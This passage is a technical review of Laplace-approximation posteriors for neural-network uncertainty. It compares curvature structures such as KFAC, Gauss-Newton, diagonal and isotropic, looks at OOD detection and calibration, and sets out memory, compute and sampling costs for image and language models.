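For detecting unfamiliar inputs, a posterior's average width matters less than how its width varies between inputs. Curvature should help most here, because it determines which directions the data leave unconstrained, but Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2024) found the opposite in *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation*. They put a Laplace posterior on the last layer of ResNet-18 and then removed the curvature, leaving only the prior's covariance, $\tau^{-1}I$.

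The table gives the AUROC times 100 for OOD inputs, first for images that resemble the training classes ("near") and then for less similar ones ("far").

| Last-layer covariance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, top probability as score | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 |
| KFAC | 88.02 / 90.73 | 80.30 / 77.77 | 81.73 / 88.94 |
| Gauss-Newton | 88.94 / 91.54 | 81.44 / 80.00 | 81.84 / 89.39 |
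| Empirical Fisher | 89.54 / 92.09 | 81.66 / 80.17 | 81.86 / 89.45 |
| Prior only | 90.01 / 92.50 | 81.45 / 80.79 | 81.88 / 89.45 |

The prior-only posterior is the best of the four Laplace variants in four columns and ties for best in a fifth, but the margins are small. On ImageNet-200, the four variants score within a few tenths of a point of one another, except for KFAC on the distant images, and all do worse than using the top probability without a posterior. Removing the curvature left calibration about the same.

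The KFAC row almost exactly matches the row without a posterior on both CIFAR datasets. Its posterior was probably so narrow that it hardly changed the predictions, in which case these results are weak evidence about Kronecker structure. The full Gauss-Newton matrix, which has a richer structure, did better than KFAC in every column. The empirical Fisher matrix did better still, although it is less principled. Its gradients use the true labels, so examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently add much less to it than to the Gauss-Newton matrix. In a two-class problem, an example whose true class gets a probability of 0.99 adds 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher matrix and 0.0099 to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Apart from KFAC, the ranking is therefore what one would expect if less curvature were better.

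One can work out what a prior-only posterior does. Let $\phi$ be the input to the last layer. Every logit then has the same variance, $\lVert\phi\rVert^2/\tau$, and a MacKay-style correction turns the logit $w_c^\top\phi$ of class $c$ into

$$\frac{w_c^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\pi\lVert\phi\rVert^2/(8\tau)}}.$$

If the prior is weak, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the length of $\phi$ cancels out, so confidence depends only on the direction of the features. This may be a useful score for detecting unfamiliar images, but it contains no information about which weights the training data determined, so calling it epistemic uncertainty is hard to justify.

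Zhdanov and colleagues report that they chose the prior precision $\tau$ for every variant by maximising the model evidence, but it is also unclear how this worked for the variant without curvature. Without curvature, the part of the log evidence that depends on $\tau$ is $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, which is largest at $\tau=0$, where the variance is infinite. The tuning must therefore have used the curvature, unless the search stopped early.

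*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) applies the same simplification to whole language models. If $g$ is the gradient of a predicted probability with respect to all weights, the epistemic variance is approximately $g^\top\Sigma g$. Setting $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$ makes this approximation proportional to $\lVert g\rVert^2$, which can be computed with one backward pass and no training data.

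There are two main arguments for an isotropic covariance. First, most curvature eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, so the prior determines the variance in most directions. Second, the training data of large language models are usually unavailable, so any curvature has to come from substitute data, which can be worse than using no curvature. For example, when the curvature for a classifier of newsgroup posts came from a single topic area, the estimated uncertainty was too low on that area. The resulting ranking of inputs had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the ranking from the full data, compared with 0.98 for the isotropic covariance. A richer structure would fit the substitute curvature more closely but would not correct its errors.

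The argument from small eigenvalues is less convincing. An isotropic covariance can be nearly right in most directions and still be wrong in the ones that matter for predictions. Suppose the posterior precision is 1,001 in one direction and 1 in another, and two inputs have gradients of length 1, the first along the first direction and the second along the other. The true variances of their outputs are about 0.001 and 1. An isotropic covariance gives both the same variance, so the familiar input no longer has a lower variance than the unfamiliar one.

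In tests on small synthetic problems, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference, adding a Laplace covariance barely improved on the gradient norm for classification, but it raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.81 to 0.97 for a nonlinear regression. A likely reason is that the gradient of a probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is large near a decision boundary whatever the covariance. Regression has no such factor, so the pattern of uncertainty depends more on the covariance. Richer structure may therefore be more useful for regression tasks, such as predicting a car's position, than for the classification tasks that dominate this literature.

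Grünefeld and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a poor check of epistemic uncertainty, and they did not test it. When an input is far from a linear classifier's boundary, nearly all plausible boundaries put it on the same side, so a correct posterior gives a confident prediction however unlike the training data the input is. On this view, a closer approximation to the true posterior need not detect unfamiliar inputs better, even in theory.

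Alone, the gradient norm predicted wrong answers from four language models at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 on factual questions from TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Combined with the uncertainty of the output probabilities, it reached 0.63 on TruthfulQA, against 0.60 for those probabilities alone. A Laplace covariance was not tested on these models, so it is unknown whether curvature would have helped.

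### A badly chosen prior can hide the effect of structure

Defenders of richer structure can reply that most of these comparisons mix up the pattern of variances across inputs with their overall scale. Suppose two inputs have true logit variances of 1 and 9, and one approximation gives 5 and 5 while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the second approximation's variances by ten makes them correct, but no constant can correct the first's. Without that rescaling, the first may well look better calibrated. The scale depends heavily on the prior precision, so a test with a badly chosen prior precision may provide no evidence about structure.

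Pal and Rai show that maximising the model evidence, a common way of choosing the prior precision, is unreliable. The chosen value depends on $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, which changes when one rescales the weights of a ReLU network without changing its function. In the two-weight network above, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(3,\tfrac13)$ give identical outputs, but the chosen prior precision is about 0.50 for the first and 0.11 for the second. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, 20 random rescalings changed the chosen prior precision by a factor of up to four and individual predicted probabilities by up to 0.26.

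Their remedy is to rescale each hidden unit to a fixed balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the posterior. All equivalent versions of a network then get the same prior precision and predictions. The balance is a number between 0 and 1, which they choose using the model evidence.

On a plain convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard KFAC posterior had an accuracy of 77% but an average confidence of only 53%. Balancing the weights first raised the confidence to 64% and lowered the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130 and the NLL from 0.88 to 0.73, without changing the structure of the covariance. The gain in calibration is about ten times the difference between the diagonal and KFAC in the Fashion-MNIST experiment of Fifen and colleagues, although the networks differ. The posterior was still clearly underconfident after balancing, so the prior precision may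 not have been the only problem.

This defence does not explain every negative result. Pal and Rai found no improvement on ResNets with a last-layer posterior, because ordinary training had already left those networks well balanced. Zhdanov and colleagues used the same kind of network and posterior, so poor scaling of the weights is unlikely to explain their finding, though their KFAC posterior may have been too narrow for another reason.

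### A comparison that would isolate structure

None of these experiments varies only the structure and gives each structure a fair chance. Fifen and colleagues kept the prior precision fixed, which favours the posterior it was chosen for. Zhdanov and colleagues tuned it for each variant, but with a criterion that breaks down without curvature. A cleaner comparison could go as follows:

1. Train several networks of about 10,000 weights from different random starts. At this size, the exact precision matrix takes less than a gigabyte.
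2. Balance the weights of each network.
3. Compute every covariance from the same training examples, for the same layers: isotropic, diagonal, KFAC, eigenvalue-corrected KFAC, a sum of two Kronecker products, and exact.
4. Choose the prior precision separately for each one, by the NLL on the same held-out data and with the same number of trials.
5. Make linearised predictions with all of them and compare the results network by network.

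Reporting the results twice would help, once as tuned and once with each covariance multiplied by a constant so that all have the same average predictive variance on the held-out data. Users could choose a posterior from the tuned results. In the matched results, the posteriors would differ only in how they distribute the variance over inputs and outputs, which is what structure is supposed to improve. The measures should include the NLL and the AUROC for detecting errors and OOD inputs, and the OOD inputs should not be used for tuning. The comparison should also include a network with a single fitted temperature.

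The most informative comparison would be between the isotropic and exact covariances. If the exact one is no better after tuning, any Kronecker approximation has little to gain on that task, and work on the prior or on covering several peaks would be more useful. If it is clearly better, the remaining rows would show how much of that improvement each structure retains. On somewhat larger networks, the Lanczos posterior could replace the exact one in this test, since it came within a divergence of 0.0001 of the exact posterior on the CIFAR-10 network with 673,000 weights.

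## Memory, computing time and cost per prediction

A small gain in calibration may be worth having if it takes little extra memory and time. A Laplace posterior requires computing resources to estimate the curvature, store it, invert or factorise it, and make predictions. The first three steps happen once per trained network, but prediction is repeated for every input, so a posterior that is quick to fit can still be slow to use.

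### How the structures scale

The table shows how memory and computing time grow for a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, which has $d^2$ weights. A low-rank approximation uses $R$ eigenvectors, and a sum of Kronecker products has $K$ terms. The last layer has $h$ inputs and $C$ classes. The adapters have rank $r$, and the posterior keeps $k$ components of each large Kronecker factor.

| Posterior | Estimating | Numbers stored | Factorising | Drawing one set of weights |
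|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One pass over the data | $d^2$ | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| One Kronecker product | One pass | $2d^2$ | $d^3$ | $d^3$ |
| Sum of $K$ products | One pass per task, or tens of passes to fit the sum to the examples | $2Kd^2$ | $d^3$ for $K=2$; beyond that, iterative, with $Kd^3$ per step | As for factorising |
| Low rank | About $R$ passes | $Rd^2$ | $R^2d^2$ | $Rd^2$ |
| Last layer, one product | One forward pass | $h^2+C^2$ | $h^3+C^3$ | $hC(h+C)$ |
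| Adapters, compressed product | One pass | About $2dk$ | $dk^2$ | $drk$ |

### Storage for a large layer

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. The next table lists the memory needed to store several posteriors over these weights, at four bytes per number.

| Structure | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| One Kronecker product | 33.6 million | 134 MB |
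| Three Kronecker products | 101 million | 403 MB |
| 100 eigenvectors | 1.7 billion | 6.7 GB |
| Full block | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 1.1 million GB |
| Rank-8 adapter, one product per matrix | 33.6 million | 134 MB |
| The same, compressed to 10 components | 82,000 | 0.3 MB |

For a layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs, the two factors hold $a/b+b/a$ times as many numbers as the weights. This ratio is 2 for a square layer and larger for any other shape. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has 45 million weights, and its factors hold about three times as many numbers, 138 million. A 3 by 3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels has nine times as many inputs as outputs, so its ratio is 9.1. This is why KFAC took 587 MB for ResNet-50 in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, six times as much as the diagonal. Since the factors are symmetric, storing only half of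 each would halve these figures.

Each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 blocks has four square matrices and three larger ones. Storing the factors of one Kronecker product per matrix would take 70 GB, almost filling an 80 GB GPU, while the weights take 13 GB at two bytes each.

Each additional product in a sum adds 33.6 million numbers for the square layer. The exception is a sum of exactly two products, whose exact inverse takes no more memory than one product. However, one of those two products has to be the prior. Merging a longer sum with the power method also reduces it to the size of one product.

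A rank-8 adapter has 256 times fewer weights than the layer it adapts, but without Laplace-LoRA's compression, its Kronecker factors would take as much memory as the full layer's factors. An adapter on LLaMA2's output layer would need even more memory, because the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give it a gradient factor with a billion entries. Even with compression, the frozen weights remain in memory, and every prediction runs through all of them.

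### Fitting the posterior

With one product per layer, factorising takes little time, about $7\times10^{10}$ operations for each factor of the square layer, and the pass over the data takes most of it. Schnaus and colleagues estimate that this pass adds about one training epoch per task, with steps slightly slower than ordinary training steps. A network that trained for 90 epochs would need about 1% more time.

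Using the posterior as a prior for a new task adds computation to every training step. The gradient of the quadratic penalty, $B(W-W_0)A$, takes $2d^3$ multiplications whatever the batch size. The total is similar to ordinary training, as Schnaus and colleagues describe it, only when the batch is large enough. A forward and backward pass for $m$ tokens takes about $3md^2$ multiplications, so in the square layer the penalty takes as long as the rest of the step at about 2,700 tokens. With 400 tokens, it takes almost seven times as long as the rest of the step. This is rarely a problem for image classifiers, because a convolution uses its weights at many positions in every image.

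For Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B, Yang and colleagues measured the time and memory used by 10,000 training steps, with and without computing the Kronecker factors every 1,000 steps. Computing the factors increased memory use by 1% to 4% and time by 2% to 14%. A user needs to compute them only once, which would cut the added time to about a tenth. The overhead is small partly because the training was long, with 10,000 steps going through the smallest dataset 62 times.

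The individual timings look unreliable, though. The added time is exactly 155 seconds for both Winogrande sets, although one has four times as many examples. It is exactly 641 seconds for both ARC sets, although one is twice as large. The overhead is probably still small, but these figures don't show how it grows with the number of examples.

Variational methods pay during training instead. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA takes about 1.2 times as much training as ordinary LoRA and adds 0.42 million parameters. Samplawski and colleagues compared ScalaBL with BLoB on an 80 GB GPU:

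| Model | Method | Extra parameters | Peak training memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScalaBL | 912 | 22.8 GB | 1,050 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BLoB | 1.6 million | 23.5 GB | 1,064 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ScalaBL | 2,064 | 72.4 GB | 2,560 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | BLoB | 5.3 million | 74.0 GB | 2,740 s |

ScalaBL needs about two thousand times fewer extra parameters than BLoB but saves only 2% to 3% of the memory, because the frozen model takes up most of it. Each extra parameter takes about 16 bytes, including its gradient and optimiser state, so 5.3 million of them account for only 85 MB of the 1.7 GB difference. The rest may come from ScalaBL leaving out Flipout, a technique BLoB uses to give each example in a batch its own noise.

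### Sampling

Averaging over $S$ sampled networks takes $S$ forward passes, so the 100 samples that Schnaus and colleagues used require about 100 times as much computation per prediction as a single network. Fewer samples are often enough, because the error of the average shrinks only with the square root of $S$. If a class probability varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten draws has a typical error of 0.06, and the average of 100 draws has a typical error of 0.02. Samplawski and colleagues found that using more than about ten samples brought no further benefit for ScalaBL or BLoB on Winogrande-small.

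Drawing the weights can take longer than making a prediction with them. With one Kronecker product, a draw for the square layer takes two multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, as much arithmetic as passing 8,192 tokens through the layer. Using each draw for many inputs reduces the computing time per prediction. One can keep all $S$ networks in memory, which takes as much space as an ensemble, or collect many inputs and change the weights between passes. The second option doesn't suit a chatbot that has to answer each question immediately, because it can't wait for a large batch.

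Another option is to sample the layer's output instead of its weights. Let $v_j$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the two factors, with eigenvalues $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_i$. For a fixed input $a$, the random part of the output has independent components along the $u_i$, with variances

$$\sum_j\frac{(v_j^\top a)^2}{N\alpha_j\beta_i+\tau}.$$

Sampling these takes about $3d^2$ multiplications instead of $2d^3$ and includes the prior exactly. But every input then gets its own draw. In a language model, the tokens of a text should all pass through the same sampled weights, and this shortcut loses the resulting correlations.

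After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, one can add the adapter to the frozen weight matrix and predict as fast as with the original model. This advantage is lost with a distribution over adapters, because each sampled adapter gives a different sum.

### Gradients at prediction time

Linearised prediction needs the derivatives of the outputs for every new input, which takes one backward pass per output. Laplace-LoRA works this way, so a question with four possible answers takes one forward and four backward passes. A backward pass through frozen weights takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the total is comparable to five forward passes.

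The backward passes also need the intermediate activations, which ordinary prediction can discard layer by layer. Samplawski and colleagues could not run Laplace-LoRA on Qwen2.5-32B with an 80 GB GPU, even with one-byte weights and one question at a time. The weights take about 33 GB at that precision, so everything else needed more than 45 GB. ScalaBL trained on the same GPU with two-byte weights.

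The number of outputs matters even more for free text. Computing all the derivatives for LLaMA2's next token would take 32,000 backward passes, one for each token in its vocabulary. For object detection, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues took small steps along random directions instead. This method avoids the backward passes, because each direction needs one extra forward pass regardless of the number of outputs.

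### Carrying variances forward through the network

*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither sampling nor backward passes. The method computes a mean and a variance for every activation and passes these from layer to layer. It linearises each activation function separately, around the mean of its input, whereas ordinary linearised prediction expands the whole network in its weights.

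Consider a linear layer $z=Wa$ with a diagonal posterior. If the activations are independent of the weights and of one another, the mean of $z$ is the product of the means, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(z_i)=\sum_j\Big[\mathbb E(a_j)^2\,\text{Var}(W_{ij})+\mathbb E(W_{ij})^2\,\text{Var}(a_j)+\text{Var}(a_j)\,\text{Var}(W_{ij})\Big].$$

The first term is uncertainty from this layer's weights, the second is uncertainty from earlier layers, and the third is their interaction. Suppose an activation has mean 2 and variance 0.5, and its weight has mean 3 and variance 0.1. Their product has mean 6 and variance $0.4+4.5+0.05=4.95$. The method then treats $z$ as Gaussian, although a product of Gaussians is not Gaussian.

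At each activation function $g$, the method multiplies the variance by $g'(\mathbb E z)^2$. For $\max(0,z)$, this factor is 1 if the mean is positive and 0 if it is negative, which can be badly wrong when the mean is near zero. If $z$ has mean $-0.1$ and variance 1, the method outputs exactly zero with no uncertainty, while the true output is positive 46% of the time and has a variance of about 0.3. In attention layers, the method treats only the values as random and fixes the queries and keys at their means, so the output variance omits uncertainty about which tokens the model should attend to.

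When the method keeps only variances, its computation scales like that of an ordinary forward pass. Li and colleagues measured the time per image in milliseconds for a vision transformer with a diagonal posterior, classifying CIFAR-10 images one at a time on an H100 GPU.

| Prediction | Posterior over several layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Sampled networks | 190.8 | 188.7 |
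| Linearised | 17.2 | 5.5 |
| Layer by layer, with covariances between values | 14.7 | – |
| Layer by layer, variances only | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Carrying variances forward adds 16% to the time of a single pass. Dropping the covariances between an attention layer's values saves most of the computing time. It changed the NLL by at most 0.01 on the five image datasets tested.

The last-layer method could sample faster than the measured times suggest. Only the last layer is random, so everything before it is the same for all draws, and one full pass plus 50 small multiplications would be enough. The measured 188.7 ms is about the time of 50 full passes, so the code must have recomputed the fixed layers for every draw. Saving the output of the fixed layers also helps when more layers are random. Li and colleagues made only the last two blocks uncertain in their experiments on transformers of this kind.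 The model has twelve blocks, so saving the output of the tenth would reduce the computation for 50 samples to about nine full passes, or 34 ms.

None of these timings are for Kronecker-structured posteriors. When Li and colleagues use such a posterior, they add part of the prior to each factor, the shortcut that can make variances a hundred times too small. They also reconstruct blocks of the large covariance matrix to find the covariance between two output units. As written, this step seems to mix up row-by-row and column-by-column order, the error that Dangel and colleagues warn about. The reconstruction should also be unnecessary, because the covariance formula for a matrix normal distribution gives the covariance between the two units directly.

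The faster layer-by-layer method can also be less accurate. On three language tasks with GPT-2, an early language model, it was 4.5 to 11 points less accurate than linearised prediction, and it did no better than chance on one of them. On images, it had a lower NLL than linearised prediction on four of five datasets when the attention layers were treated as uncertain. However, Li and colleagues fitted an extra scale for the variances on held-out data for their own layer-by-layer method, which may explain part of that advantage.

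### Ensembles and dropout on the same budget

An ensemble of five networks takes five training runs and five passes per prediction. The comparison with alternatives below assumes that the sampling methods also use five passes.

| Method | Training | Memory, in copies of the network | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 runs | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout, five masks | 1 run | 1 | 5 |
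| Diagonal posterior, five samples | 1 run and 1 pass over the data | 2 | 5 |
| KFAC posterior, five samples | 1 run and 1 pass | At least 3; about 7 for ResNet-50 | 5 |
| Diagonal posterior, variances carried forward | 1 run and 1 pass | 2 | About 1.2 |
| Last-layer posterior | 1 run and 1 forward pass | Usually little more than 1 | About 1 |

A Laplace approximation takes less computation to train than an ensemble, but it does not always take less memory. For ResNet-50, five complete networks take less space than one network with its KFAC factors. At prediction time, sampling from the posterior is no faster than running an ensemble with as many members as there are samples.

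For fine-tuned language models, an ensemble of adapters needs much less memory than an ensemble of whole networks. Five adapters for Qwen2.5-7B have 19 million weights in total and take up 75 MB, compared with about 15 GB for the model they share. If ordinary fine-tuning takes about as long as ScalaBL, training all five adapters takes about an hour and a half.

Published comparisons seldom give every method the same computing budget. Samplawski and colleagues gave the ensemble three adapters and gave dropout, BLoB and ScalaBL ten passes each. For Qwen2.5-7B on Winogrande-small, dropout's ten passes gave an NLL of 1.90, no better than a single network's. The ensemble reached 1.33 and ScalaBL 0.51. With the 32-billion-weight model, the ensemble had a lower NLL than ScalaBL on four of the six question sets, despite using fewer than a third as many passes. ScalaBL was slightly better on Winogrande-small,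 and they tied on BoolQ.

In the later benchmark by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, ScalaBL and a set of ten adapters each used ten passes per prediction. ScalaBL did better, although the adapters took ten times as many training runs. The better method therefore depends on the model and on how badly ordinary fine-tuning overfits. Any posterior that takes ten passes must also improve enough on temperature scaling to warrant the extra computation, since temperature scaling takes one pass and a single stored number.

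### Which structure for which budget

If predictions have to be fast and the aim is calibration on inputs similar to the training data, temperature scaling is the natural first choice. If the ranking of inputs by uncertainty also matters, a last-layer posterior adds almost no time to each prediction. It usually fits easily in memory when stored as one Kronecker product, except in language models, whose large vocabularies make the output layer large. A device with little memory can hold a diagonal posterior over the whole network or the sparse form of Lee and colleagues, which takes about as much space.

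One Kronecker product per layer, with the exact prior, suits medium-sized networks on a server. It is especially suitable for regression with few outputs, where linearised prediction needs few backward passes and correlations between weights are more likely to matter. For language models with billions of weights, compressed factors on the adapters are practical for questions with a few possible answers. For longer texts or models above about 30 billion weights, a sampled method such as ScalaBL or a small ensemble of adapters is easier to run.

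Sums of several Kronecker products are hardest to justify at prediction time, because they take more memory and usually lack an exact inverse. They are best suited to training on a sequence of tasks, where new tasks add products anyway and the power method can merge them with little computation. If the merged matrix serves only as a training penalty, the user can delete it after training and predict with a single network, using no extra memory or computing time.
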